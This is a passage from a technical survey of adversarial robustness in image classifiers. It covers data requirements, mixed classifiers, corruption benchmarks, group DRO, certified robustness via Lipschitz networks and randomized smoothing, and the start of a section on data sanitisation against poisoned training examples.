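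### Why robust learning can need more data

Training may fail to find a robust and accurate classifier, even if one exists, when there are too few examples. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) show how large this effect can be in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*. Their examples form two clouds centred on θ and −θ, where each of the d coordinates of θ has a typical size of 1. The noise in each coordinate has a standard deviation σ that grows like d^(1/4).

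A simple learner reverses the sign of the examples labelled −1, averages all n examples to get weights w, and classifies a new input x by the sign of w·x.

1. Even with one training example, w contains enough of θ for the correct label's score to be about d on average. If σ is a small enough multiple of d^(1/4), random noise rarely overturns a score this large, and clean accuracy is at least 99%.
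2. An ℓ∞ attack lowers the score by ε‖w‖₁. With one example, w is mostly noise, so ‖w‖₁ is roughly σd and the attack removes about εσd. This exceeds the score if ε is larger than about 1/σ.
3. Averaging n examples reduces the noise in each weight to σ/√n. For the score to survive the attack, n must be at least about ε²σ², which grows like ε²√d.

For a fixed attack budget ε, increasing the number of input values from 100 to 10,000 raises the number of examples needed for robust learning about tenfold, while one example is still enough for clean accuracy. Schmidt and colleagues prove that no learning algorithm can do much better. With too few examples, the best estimate of each coordinate of θ is smaller than ε. An attacker can then subtract the whole estimate from the input, making the two classes indistinguishable to anyone who has only the training data.

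Unlike the example with the reliable feature, this task has a classifier that is both accurate and robust, and a learner will find it given enough data. In practice, either kind of task could cause the same loss of clean accuracy. One way to tell them apart is to check whether clean and robust accuracy keep rising together as the data set grows.

Experiments with more data give some support to the second explanation. On SVHN, which has more than 600,000 training images, Schmidt and colleagues found that clean accuracy stopped improving well before robust accuracy did. On CIFAR-10, the generated images described earlier helped raise both clean and robust accuracy well above the 2017 results. Some of the extra data can be unlabelled, because a penalty on unstable predictions, like the one in TRADES, needs no labels. Zhai, Cai and colleagues improved robustness on MNIST and CIFAR-10 this way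 in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data* (2019). *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) likewise concludes that the difficulty lies in learning robust classifiers that generalise, and that the amount of training data is very important.

More data may not remove the loss of accuracy, though. *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models* (2020) cites a proof that more data can widen the accuracy gap between robust and ordinary models. Tsipras and colleagues saw something similar on MNIST, where adversarial training improved clean accuracy when there were few training examples, but ordinary training overtook it when there were more.

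The number of examples needed for robust learning also depends on the kind of data. Schmidt and colleagues describe a second task in which every input value is either +1 or −1. Rounding each value to the nearer of the two undoes any perturbation smaller than 1, so one example is enough for robust learning, as it is for ordinary learning. MNIST digits are nearly black and white, and adding a similar rounding step greatly reduced the number of examples a robust network needed. It made no noticeable difference on CIFAR-10. The nearly black-and-white images may be why robust accuracy on MNIST rose so early.

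### Reducing the cost

Adding clean images to adversarial training mostly trades robust accuracy for clean accuracy. When Tsipras and colleagues made half of each CIFAR-10 batch clean, with a perturbation budget of 8/255, clean accuracy rose from 79.6% to 84.7% but robust accuracy fell from 41.9% to 37.6%.

Hou and Liu give the network the expected size of the attack as an extra input, which adjusts its internal calculations. With only 4.6% more parameters, their ResNet-18 reached 93.9% accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images and 45.2% under attack at 8/255. But the two accuracies came from different settings of the extra input, and users rarely know whether an image has been attacked and therefore which setting to use. The method also did badly in one test with a wider network on Tiny-ImageNet, where robust accuracy at 8/255 was 21.8%, compared with 39.6% for a network trained only at that attack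 size.

Mixed classifiers combine the outputs of an ordinary network and a robust one. Bai, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *MixedNUTS*, give each label the probability

(1 − α) × p_ordinary + α × p_robust,

with α at least 0.5. They first convert the ordinary network's output to 100% for its preferred label and zero for the rest. When the networks disagree, the robust one then wins only if it prefers its own label to the ordinary network's label by more than (1 − α)/α.

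For example, if α is 0.6, the robust network needs a lead of about 67 percentage points. If it gives "cat" 80% and "dog" 10%, the mixture outputs "cat" even when an attacker has made the ordinary network output "dog". If it gives "cat" 45% and "dog" 30%, the ordinary network's prediction determines the answer. Mixing works if the robust network is more confident when it is right, even under attack, than when it is wrong on a clean image. Bai and colleagues found this pattern in many robust networks. They strengthen it by transforming the robust network's scores to widen large leads and shrink small ones. The transformation has only three adjustable numbers, and neither network needs further training.

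On CIFAR-100, the mixture had a clean accuracy of 83.08%, 7.86 points higher than the best single robust network Bai and colleagues compared it with. Its robust accuracy was 41.80%, only 0.87 points lower. It reached 95.19% clean and 69.71% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, and 81.48% and 58.50% on ImageNet. They tested it with AutoAttack and with attacks designed for the mixture, because converting the ordinary network's output removes its gradient and could cause gradient masking. The mixture must run two networks for every input.

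Bunzel reports that MixedNUTS loses the least clean accuracy among the CIFAR-10 models at 8/255, scoring 4.27 points below the best ordinary model. That would put its clean accuracy at 95.23%, which matches the accuracy of an earlier mixed classifier from *Improving the Accuracy-Robustness Trade-Off of Classifiers via Adaptive Smoothing* (2023) rather than that of MixedNUTS.

Mixing would not help in Tsipras and colleagues' example, because the reliable feature is always +1 or −1, and its value does not indicate when it is wrong. Robust image classifiers, however, tend to have low confidence when they are wrong, so at least part of the accuracy loss on images is avoidable.

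## Does protection against noise also protect against attacks?

Most classifiers have to deal with blurred, dark or grainy images, but few face an attacker. Networks can be trained to handle such images with almost no loss of accuracy on clean ones, but this training mostly doesn't stop attacks. Protection carries over better from attacks to noise, although adversarial training also makes networks worse under some natural changes, such as fog.

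### How researchers measure natural robustness

The standard test is ImageNet-C, from *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019). It applies 15 corruptions to ImageNet's test photographs, each at five severities. Three corruptions add noise, four blur the picture, four imitate weather or daylight (snow, frost, fog and brightness), and four are digital (contrast, elastic stretching, pixelation and JPEG compression). Unlike an attack, these corruptions do not depend on the model, and the test averages results over them. Hendrycks and Dietterich discourage training on the 15 corruptions, because the test is meant to measure how well a network handles changes it was not trained on.

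Some corruptions are harder than others, so the score compares each network with AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. For each corruption c, with s for the severity,

CE(c) = Σₛ error(c, s) / Σₛ AlexNet's error(c, s).

The mean corruption error (mCE) is the average over the 15 corruptions, as a percentage, and lower is better. ResNet-50, a much newer network, scored 76.7, so it made about 23% fewer mistakes than AlexNet on corrupted images, compared with 45% fewer on clean ones. Hendrycks and Dietterich conclude that networks had become more accurate but hardly any better at withstanding corruption.

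These scores are sensitive to small details. The public ImageNet-C files are JPEGs, so every image also has slight compression damage, which a person can hardly see. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, tested a network trained on Gaussian noise, random noise that follows a bell curve. Under the most severe Gaussian noise, the network was 57% accurate when they added the noise directly but only 10% accurate on the public files.

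ImageNet-C also omits many natural changes. *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes ?* (2019) points out that it has no occlusions, translations or rotations. Later test sets cover a wider range. *Suppress and Diversify* (2026) uses two: ImageNet-C̄, which has ten new corruptions, and ImageNet-3DCC, which has twelve based on the three-dimensional layout of a scene.

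A newer problem is that large models train on images scraped from the web, which already include plenty of blur and JPEG damage. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, report that recent models' scores on older tests are levelling off near the top, and that it is unclear whether the models generalise better or have simply seen the corruptions before. They designed six distortions that should be unfamiliar even to these models. The best models still matched or beat the best human observers, although people used to outperform models on such tests. But in *SwordBench* (2026), ordinary Gaussian noise visibly reduced the accuracy of CLIP, a widely used model that matches images with text, from the third severity level.

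### AugMix

Data augmentation means training on altered copies of the training images. Training on one kind of blur or noise often fails to help with another, because the network learns the particular corruption. AugMix, from Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues (2019), in *AugMix*, therefore varies the changes as much as possible without making the image unrecognisable:

1. Make three altered copies of an image, each with one to three random operations, such as a rotation or a reduction in the number of colours.
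2. Average the three copies with random weights.
3. Blend the result with the original image in a random proportion.
4. Repeat the process to get a second mixed image, and add a penalty if the network's predictions for the original and the two mixed images differ.

AugMix's penalty resembles the one in TRADES, but AugMix draws its changes to the input at random instead of searching for the worst one. This takes much less compute, but nothing steers the random draws toward the rare directions an attacker would use.

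Hendrycks and colleagues left out every operation that overlaps with the test corruptions. On CIFAR-10-C, the CIFAR-10 version of the test, AugMix reduced the average error of four networks from 29.0% to 12.5%, and their clean error also fell slightly, from 5.4% to 5.1%. Adversarial training reduced the error on corrupted images only to 27.2% and raised the clean error to 17.3%. On ImageNet-C, AugMix lowered ResNet-50's mCE from 80.6 to 68.4. (The starting score differs from Hendrycks and Dietterich's 76.7 for the same architecture, so comparisons between papers need care.)

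Most of the gain came from using varied augmentations. In one CIFAR-10 network, random chains of operations reduced the error from 26.9% to 17.0%, mixing the chains reduced it to 13.1%, and adding the penalty reduced it to 11.2%. *From Snow to Rain* (2026) compares AugMix with methods that use an image generator to add realistic snow and rain during training, and reports that hand-designed operations can still fail when corruption is severe.

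### Errors in noise imply nearby errors

Ford and colleagues argue that noise and attacks expose the same weakness. Their argument is simplest for a linear classifier. Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in each input value moves an image towards or away from the decision boundary by a random amount, also with standard deviation σ, however many values the image has. If the classifier gets a share μ of the noisy copies wrong, the ℓ2 distance from the original image to the boundary must be

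d = −σΦ⁻¹(μ),

where Φ⁻¹(μ) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share μ of the curve below it. For an error rate of 1%, this point is −2.33, so with σ at 0.1 the boundary is 0.23 away. A typical noisy copy of a CIFAR-10 image is 5.54 away, more than 20 times as far. A classifier that fails on one noisy copy in a hundred therefore has an adversarial example very close to the original.

The formula also shows that a good result in noise guarantees little. For the boundary to be 0.5 away, a common ℓ2 budget, the classifier could misclassify only about three in ten million noisy copies. For a distance of 1, the limit is less than one in 10²³. No test could measure an error rate that low, as in the earlier example with 3,072 weights.

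Ford and colleagues found that the formula describes neural networks fairly well, even though the networks are not linear. For each test image, they found the noise level that gave a 1% error rate and used PGD to look for the nearest error. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, the results for most images were close to the linear prediction. Training on noise also moved the nearest errors further away, and adversarial training improved accuracy on noisy images.

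Part of the link between robustness to noise and robustness to attacks holds for every classifier. Suppose a classifier mislabels a share μ of an image's noisy copies, where μ is below one half and the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ. By the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, at least half of the copies are then within a distance of −σΦ⁻¹(μ) of an error, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal cumulative distribution function.

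But the theorem is about the noisy copies, and the clean image could be further from any error than they are. For example, Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained MNIST network resists small perturbations but does no better in noise than an ordinary network. The theorem also gives only a maximum distance to the nearest error, which may be much closer. A high error rate in noise is therefore evidence that a network is vulnerable, but a low one is not good evidence that it is safe.

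Testing on noisy inputs is still an easy way to catch bad defences. Ford and colleagues tested several published ImageNet defences that had turned out to rely on gradient masking, and none improved accuracy in Gaussian noise. The MNIST network shows that a defence can fail this check and still be robust to small perturbations, so failure is a reason for suspicion but doesn't prove that a defence is bad.

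A more recent experiment found that robustness to noise and robustness to attacks do not always change together. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) progressively narrowed one internal layer of image classifiers. Accuracy on CIFAR-10-C fell from 77.2% to 50.2%, and clean accuracy also fell, but robustness to attacks was low throughout. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because robustness to attacks had little room to fall.

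### The frequency account

Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, explain why the same training helps against some corruptions and hurts against others. Any image is a sum of wave patterns. Low-frequency patterns change gradually across the picture, as the brightness of a sky does, while high-frequency patterns change from one pixel to the next. Natural images consist mostly of low frequencies. Random noise has a larger share of high frequencies than natural images do, and blur mainly removes high frequencies. Fog and contrast changes mostly affect low frequencies.

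An ordinary network uses both the low-frequency content of an image and its fine, high-frequency detail. Yin and colleagues removed so much of the low-frequency content from ImageNet photographs that people could hardly see what was left, and a network trained on these images was still about 50% accurate. Training on Gaussian noise or adversarial examples makes a network rely less on fine detail and more on low frequencies, so it should do better under noise and blur but worse under fog and contrast changes.

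The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10-C for five versions of the same network. A low-pass filter removes high frequencies from the image before it reaches the network. AutoAugment is a mixture of image transformations that an automatic search selected for clean accuracy. Yin and colleagues left out the transformations that change brightness or contrast.

| Test images | Ordinary training | Gaussian noise | Adversarial training | Low-pass filter | AutoAugment |
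|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 96.3% | 93.7% | 87.3% | 92.4% | 96.9% |
| Shot noise (grain from low light) | 67.7% | 92.3% | 82.8% | 74.5% | 78.3% |
| Gaussian blur | 72.7% | 79.1% | 82.1% | 89.3% | 88.4% |
| Fog | 90.0% | 71.9% | 72.6% | 81.9% | 94.6% |
| Contrast | 82.3% | 57.0% | 77.0% | 69.2% | 95.3% |
| Average of 15 corruptions | 77.3% | 82.9% | 81.0% | 83.0% | 86.1% |

The low-pass filter is the most useful comparison because it involves no noise or attacks, yet it produces the same gains under noise and blur and the same losses under fog and contrast changes. This suggests that reliance on low frequencies causes this pattern.

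Whether adversarial training helps overall depends on how one averages the results. It raises average accuracy from 77.3% to 81.0%, but it also raises the mean corruption error (mCE) to 108, from the ordinary network's baseline of 100. The mCE averages ratios of errors, so it is strongly affected by fog, under which the error nearly triples from 10% to 27%.

The account fails in a notable case. Yin and colleagues created noise with the same mix of frequencies as fog and trained a network on it. Accuracy under the most severe fog fell from 74.3% to 46.3%. They suggest that a network can learn to ignore high frequencies fairly easily, but not low ones, because low frequencies contain most of the information that identifies an object.

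Noise and attacks cannot be told apart by frequency either. Perturbations made for an ordinary network have proportionally more high-frequency content than natural images, so some researchers proposed JPEG compression as a defence. But an ordinary network is sensitive to all but the lowest frequencies, so an attacker can use the frequencies that compression preserves. Against an adversarially trained network, the perturbations that PGD finds are already mostly low-frequency.

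### Probabilistic robustness

Corruption tests usually apply one version of each change to each image, whereas probabilistic robustness measures the share of random perturbations around an input that leave its correct prediction unchanged. If 990 of 1,000 noisy copies of a cat photograph still get the label "cat", the estimate for that photograph is 99%, but an attacker can still cause an error by using any one of the other ten.

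Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared 13 training methods on this measure in *PRBench*, using 229 models and seven data sets. Their main conclusion is that adversarial training also improves probabilistic robustness, usually by more than methods designed to improve it, and that those methods do little against attacks. The table shows results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with uniform noise of up to 0.03 or 0.12 per pixel value. The last two columns are not in the paper. They show the approximate share of all test images that the network gets right in noise, calculated by multiplying clean accuracy by probabilistic robustness.

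| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, AutoAttack | Probabilistic robustness, 0.03 | Probabilistic robustness, 0.12 | Right in noise, 0.03 | Right in noise, 0.12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.9% | 0.0% | 97.6% | 47.1% | 92.6% | 44.6% |
| Uniform noise | 94.2% | 0.0% | 99.1% | 70.5% | 93.3% | 66.4% |
| PGD | 83.8% | 46.3% | 99.6% | 94.9% | 83.5% | 79.5% |
| AT-PR | 86.4% | 44.0% | 99.7% | 95.5% | 86.1% | 82.4% |

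AT-PR is a form of adversarial training that looks for adversarial examples surrounded by a large region of other adversarial examples. It took 160 seconds per pass through the data, compared with 30 for PGD training and 3 for training on noise.

The last two columns matter because Zhang and colleagues measure probabilistic robustness only on images that the network classifies correctly without noise. They reason, fairly, that keeping a wrong answer stable has no value, but this leaves out the extra mistakes that an adversarially trained network makes on clean images. When those mistakes are included, training on noise is almost ten points better than PGD training at the smaller noise level. PGD training is better at the larger level, though a network trained on Gaussian noise does about as well there, at 79.6%. Zhang and colleagues' suggestion that separate training for noise may have little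 practical use therefore seems too strong for anyone who expects only mild noise.

A noise-trained network can also appear more robust than it is. A network trained with CVaR, which uses the random perturbations with the highest losses, had an accuracy of 33.5% under 20-step PGD but 0.0% under C&W, another standard attack. The PGD result is therefore very weak evidence of robustness.

### When the mix of groups changes

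Natural changes can also affect how often each kind of image appears, without altering any image. The *Waterbirds* data set was built to show this, using photographs of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds. Most waterbirds appear on water and most landbirds on land, and only 56 of the 4,795 training images show waterbirds on land. A network can do well on average by using the background to classify the birds, but it will fail on waterbirds shown on land.

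Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) guards against any change in the proportions of such groups. The loss on a mixture of groups can never exceed the loss on its worst group, so the problem becomes

min over w, max over groups g:  average loss on group g.

Training keeps a weight for each group, raises the weights of groups with high losses, and updates the network using the weighted losses. It takes less than 5% more time than ordinary training, but every training example needs a group label.

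Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, found that group DRO works well for large networks only with much stronger regularisation than usual. A large network can fit every training example almost perfectly, so the average loss and the worst-group loss are both close to zero and group DRO has nothing left to improve. The network can still do badly on new images from the smallest group.

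Strong regularisation prevents the perfect fit, and training then has to choose which groups to get wrong. The table shows test accuracy on Waterbirds.

| Regularisation | Ordinary training, average | Ordinary training, worst group | Group DRO, average | Group DRO, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 97.3% | 60.0% | 97.4% | 76.9% |
| Strong ℓ2 penalty | 95.7% | 21.3% | 96.6% | 84.6% |
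| Early stopping | 93.8% | 6.7% | 93.2% | 86.0% |

The strong penalty was 10,000 times the usual one. Without robust optimisation, it made performance on the worst group much worse, because ordinary training fitted the other images at the expense of the 56 unusual ones. Robust optimisation and regularisation were interchangeable for some linear models, but this network needed both.

Sagawa and colleagues say that group DRO brings no improvement with standard regularisation, which was true on CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, but not on Waterbirds. Worst-group accuracy on CelebA was 41.1% with or without group DRO, while on Waterbirds group DRO raised it by almost 17 points. Adding to each group's loss a term that is larger for smaller groups, which overfit more, raised worst-group accuracy with the strong penalty from 84.6% to 90.5% but lowered average accuracy by about three points.

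Wong (2022) writes in *Robust Learning* that ordinary training can outperform group DRO and similar methods in a fair comparison. But when Sagawa and colleagues tuned both methods on Waterbirds, group DRO still had higher accuracy on the worst group, 91.4% compared with 63.7%. The disagreement may be about which changes in the data to expect, since group DRO prepares a network only for new mixtures of the groups it trained on.

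Those mixtures contain no altered images, so group DRO gives no guarantee against an attacker who changes pixels. Adversarial training can make a network worse at handling changes in the data, although *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* (2026) finds that it can help under specific conditions.

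## Can robustness be proved rather than tested?

All the robust accuracies given so far were measured using attacks, so a stronger attack could lower any of them. A certificate is a proof that no perturbation within the budget can change a particular prediction. Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs for which the classifier's prediction is correct and has a certificate.

Suppose a classifier labels 900 of 1,000 test images correctly. An attack overturns 300 of these answers, and a certification method proves that 450 of the remaining 600 are safe. The true robust accuracy is then between 45% and 60%, because 150 images are undecided.

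Testing and proof both estimate the inner maximum of robust optimisation, which is the highest loss that an allowed perturbation can cause. An attack such as PGD gives a lower bound on this loss, while a certificate gives an upper bound. If the correct label still scores highest at the upper bound, no allowed perturbation can change the prediction.

Deciding every case exactly is usually too slow. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) notes that the problem is NP-complete for ReLU networks, so no known method is fast on every large network. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) reported that exact methods had not scaled beyond networks with about 100,000 activations. Most methods are therefore conservative and sometimes fail to certify a safe answer.

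### Bounds carried through the layers

The simplest conservative method tracks the range of values each unit in the network can take. For example, a tiny network might have inputs x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0.3, each of which an attacker can change by up to 0.2. One unit computes ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and another computes ReLU(x₁ − x₂). The score is the first unit's output minus the second's, and the network outputs "yes" if the score is positive.

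The first unit ranges from 0.9 to 1.7 and the second from 0.3 to 1.1. The method subtracts the largest second value from the smallest first value, which gives a lower bound on the score of 0.9 − 1.1 = −0.2, so it cannot certify the answer. But the first unit is smallest when x₁ is 0.8 and the second is largest when x₁ is 1.2, and an attacker cannot choose both at once. The score equals 2x₂, which never falls below 0.2, so the answer is safe.

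Tighter methods express each unit's limits as formulas in the inputs, so x₁ cancels here and the bound is exact. The corner in ReLU makes exact bounds harder to obtain. If a unit's input can range from −1 to 3, these methods typically allow any output between the true ReLU curve and the straight line joining its two ends. At an input of 0, this convex region includes outputs up to 0.75, although the true output is 0. Such errors can accumulate over many layers.

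Designers can train a network to keep these bounds tight, but this restricts what it can learn. According to Cohen and colleagues, training with one leading convex method typically reduced many of the network's weights to zero. None of the layer-by-layer methods they reviewed had worked on a network large enough for ImageNet.

### Networks with a known Lipschitz constant

A limit on how fast the scores can change gives a certificate almost for free. Suppose that moving the input by a distance r moves the vector of scores by at most Lr, in ℓ2 length. The gap between two scores closes fastest when one falls and the other rises by the same amount, and it then shrinks by √2 · Lr. The answer therefore cannot change within a radius of

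(highest score − second-highest score) / (√2 · L).

Computing the certified radius takes a single run of the network, but requires knowing its Lipschitz constant, L. *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (2025) notes that finding the exact constant is NP-hard. Designers therefore use the product of the layers' constants, which is usually far too large to be useful for an ordinary network. *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks* (2025) reports a bound of 140.6 for an ordinary MNIST network and 9.8 for one trained under a constraint. The constrained network was also slightly more accurate (97.1% vs. 96.5%). With the same gap between scores, its certified radius would be about 14 times as large.

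Most designs give every layer a constant of 1, so the product is also 1. Orthogonal matrices are the usual choice because they rotate or reflect a vector without changing its length. Brau and colleagues describe three ways to obtain them. The first uses a penalty to push the weights towards orthogonality, but this rarely makes them exactly orthogonal. The second uses a formula to convert any table of parameters into an orthogonal matrix. The third starts training from an orthogonal matrix and makes only updates that keep it orthogonal.

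The network also needs large gaps between its scores, so training typically penalises any gap smaller than √2 · Lε. A large gap shows little about robustness unless the Lipschitz constant L is known. For one CIFAR-10 image in Brau and colleagues' tutorial, an ordinary ResNet-56 had a gap of 10.2, but a perturbation of length 0.07 removed it. A network with a constant of 1 had a gap of only about 0.34 on the same image, yet this gave it a certified radius of 0.24.

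Attention, the central operation in transformers, has no finite Lipschitz constant in its standard form. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing can certify a classifier of any design by replacing its single prediction with a vote over noisy copies of the input. The method adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to many copies, runs the original classifier on each, and outputs the most common label. Cohen and colleagues call the original the base classifier and the voting version the smoothed classifier.

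Suppose the base classifier gives the most common label with probability pA and the next most common with probability pB. Cohen and colleagues prove that the vote cannot change within an ℓ2 radius of

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)),

with Φ⁻¹ as defined earlier. If σ is 0.5, pA is 0.9 and pB is 0.1, the two values of Φ⁻¹ are 1.28 and −1.28, so R is about 0.64.

For two labels, the proof has three steps.

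1. An attacker who moves the input by δ moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by δ. The only thing known about the base classifier is that it gives label A to a share pA of the original cloud.
2. Of all the classifiers that fit this description, the one that loses the most votes is linear, with its boundary at right angles to δ.
3. For that classifier, A's share after the move is Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − ‖δ‖₂/σ). This stays above one half as long as ‖δ‖₂ is less than σΦ⁻¹(pA), which equals R when pB is 1 − pA.

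In the example, a move of 0.3 could reduce A's share from 90% to 75% at worst, and a move of 0.64 could reduce it to 50%.

Ford and colleagues used the same formula to estimate the distance to the nearest error. Voting turns that estimate into a guaranteed minimum distance for the smoothed classifier, although the base classifier may still have adversarial examples very close to the input.

The base classifier has to work well on very noisy images. With σ at 0.5, a typical noisy copy of a CIFAR-10 image is at a distance of about 28 from the original, over 40 times the certified radius in the example. Cohen and colleagues trained their base classifiers on noisy images. Many newer systems first remove the noise with a diffusion model, a type of image generator, and then use a classifier trained on clean images.

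### Counting the votes

Nobody can compute pA exactly for a neural network, so it has to be estimated from samples. Cohen and colleagues used 100 noisy copies to guess the winning label and another 100,000 to estimate its probability. They replaced the estimate with a lower confidence bound, chosen so that the chance of certifying too large a radius was at most 0.1%, and set pB to 1 minus that bound. If the bound was below one half, the method abstained.

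If 90,000 of the 100,000 copies get the winning label, the lower bound is about 0.897 and the certified radius falls only from 0.64 to 0.63. With 90 out of 100 copies, the bound would be about 0.775 and the radius 0.38.

The number of copies also limits the radius. Even if all 100,000 agree, the radius is at most about 3.8σ, and with 1,000 copies it is at most 2.5σ. This limit explains a sudden drop in the MNIST results in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025). With σ at 0.25, standard smoothing certified 69.0% of images at a radius of 0.75 but none at 1.00, which is above the limit of 0.95 for 100,000 copies.

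Certifying one ImageNet photograph took Cohen and colleagues 110 seconds. *RRISE* (2026) puts the total for 50,000 images at over 1,500 hours on one graphics processor. A prediction without a certificate needs far fewer noisy copies of the image. With 100 copies it took 0.15 seconds, but the method abstained on 12% of images. An attacker could make it abstain more often by finding a perturbation that nearly ties the vote.

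A larger noise level σ allows larger certified radii but makes the images harder to recognise. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) therefore chooses σ separately for each image. The certificate is valid only if σ stays the same throughout the certified region, so a second smoothed classifier chooses σ and certifies a radius within which that choice does not change. The final radius is the smaller of the two classifiers' certified radii. Prediction takes about 60% more computation than with standard smoothing. On CIFAR-10, the method's certified accuracy at a radius of 0.75 was 20.0% higher, in relative terms, than that of earlier methods that adapt the noise to the input.

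### Why the guarantee is weak for ℓ∞ attacks

An ℓ∞ perturbation of size ε can change all d input values by ε, so its ℓ2 length can reach ε√d. An ℓ2 radius of R therefore guarantees an ℓ∞ radius of only R/√d. For the example's ℓ2 radius of 0.64, the guaranteed ℓ∞ radius is about 2.9/255 on a CIFAR-10 image and 0.4/255 on a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels.

R is the largest radius that can be proved from pA and pB alone. Cohen and colleagues show that for any perturbation longer than R, there is a base classifier with the same pA and pB for which class A loses the vote. They suspect that other kinds of noise might suit other norms better.

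Gaussian smoothing would need an ℓ2 radius of 6.1 to cover the usual ImageNet ℓ∞ budget of 4/255. With 100,000 noisy copies, σ would have to be at least 1.6, which is more than the full range from black to white. Cohen and colleagues point out that larger images can tolerate more noise because neighbouring pixels show similar things. If doubling an image's width and height allows σ to double, R and √d both double, so the ℓ∞ guarantee, R/√d, stays the same instead of shrinking.

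### The best certified accuracies

In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) report the highest certified accuracies among the Lipschitz networks they compare. Their networks use matrices that stay orthogonal during training, and shift the image features instead of using convolutions. Both operations preserve length. The largest network has two billion parameters. The table gives their best results alongside Cohen and colleagues' 2019 result on ImageNet.

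| Data set and method | ℓ2 radius | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, LipNeXt | 36/255 (0.14) | 92.7% | 81.7% |
| CIFAR-10, LipNeXt | 72/255 (0.28) | 92.7% | 68.6% |
| CIFAR-10, LipNeXt | 108/255 (0.42) | 92.7% | 55.8% |
| ImageNet, LipNeXt | 36/255 (0.14) | 57.0% | 41.2% |
| ImageNet, LipNeXt | 1 | 41.0% | 22.4% |
| ImageNet, smoothing (2019) | 1 | 57% | 37% |

At a radius of 1 on ImageNet, smoothing was already almost 15 points ahead in 2019, though Cohen and colleagues tested only 500 images. Sun and colleagues report a further 17.1% improvement over earlier smoothing methods at this radius. Hu and colleagues compare LipNeXt only with other Lipschitz networks, so their results do not show which approach is best at smaller radii. Network size also explains less of their progress than it might seem to. At 36/255 on ImageNet, an earlier network with 86 million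 parameters had reached 40.7% with the help of generated training images, which LipNeXt did not use there.

These radii are small. A radius of 36/255 allows one colour value to change by 36 brightness steps, but if the change is spread evenly over a 224 by 224 pixel colour image, each value can change by less than a tenth of a step.

The early-stopped network described earlier had a robust accuracy of 71.6% on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ2 budget of 128/255. LipNeXt's certified accuracy at this radius cannot be higher than its 55.8% at the smaller radius of 108/255, so the gap is at least 15.8 points. Some of the gap may come from attacks that missed adversarial examples, some from proofs too loose to certify inputs that are in fact robust, and some from real differences between the networks. The best empirical result on CIFAR-10, 75.28%, cannot be compared with the table because it is for an ℓ∞ budget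 of 8/255.

### What a certificate does not cover

Hu and colleagues argue that even a 0.1% chance of a false certificate makes smoothing unsuitable where security is critical. Lipschitz certificates have no such random error, but the software that computes them can be wrong. Brau and colleagues describe flaws in one published certifier. It certified 98.42% of MNIST test images as safe at a radius of 1.58, but attacks found more adversarial examples within that distance than a valid certificate would allow. Errors can also arise because a common method of estimating a layer's Lipschitz constant approaches the true value from below. If the method stops early, the estimate is too small and the certified radius is too large.

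A valid certificate covers only the stated norm and radius, so it gives no assurance against cropping or rotation, and neither does a measured robust accuracy. Certificates can use other measures of distance, and Brau and colleagues cite a certificate for text that counts edits. But someone still has to choose a measure that includes the changes an attacker would make.

A certificate also proves only that an answer is stable. If a classifier confidently labels a cat as a dog, the certificate guarantees that it will do the same for every similar image. Certified accuracy excludes such errors because test images have known labels, but images in use do not. If an attacker has altered an incoming image by less than its certified radius, the classifier would have given the original the same label, but that label may still be wrong.

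## Can corrupted training data be found and removed?

Data sanitisation removes suspicious examples before training, since a certificate cannot undo the effect of bad ones. Many models learn from emails, reviews or web pages written by strangers, so an attacker may need only a user account to add poisoned examples. Sanitisation handles isolated errors well, but a coordinated group of poisoned examples can pass most outlier detectors and still change what the model learns.

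### The Huber loss and trimming

One bad reading can shift a mean by any amount but barely moves a median. Trimming protects the mean by discarding a fixed share of the lowest and highest values before averaging. Suppose five measurements of the same quantity should read 8, 9, 10, 11 and 12, but a fault turns the 12 into 62. The mean rises from 10 to 20, but the median stays at 10, as does the mean after dropping one reading from each end.

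Huber's compromise between the mean and the median keeps every reading. For a residual r and a threshold k, the Huber loss is

r²/2 if |r| ≤ k, and k|r| − k²/2 otherwise.

With k at 3, the estimate for the five readings is 10.25, because the reading of 62 has no more influence than a reading of 13.25 would. Changing the 62 to a million would not change the estimate.

The Huber loss gives less protection in regression. An example's gradient is the slope of its loss (at most k) multiplied by its input x, so an attacker who can choose x can make the gradient very large. Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues (2019) also note in *Sever* that coordinated outliers often have a lower loss than the genuine data once a model has trained on them, so limiting large losses does little to reduce their influence.

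### Why thousands of dimensions are harder

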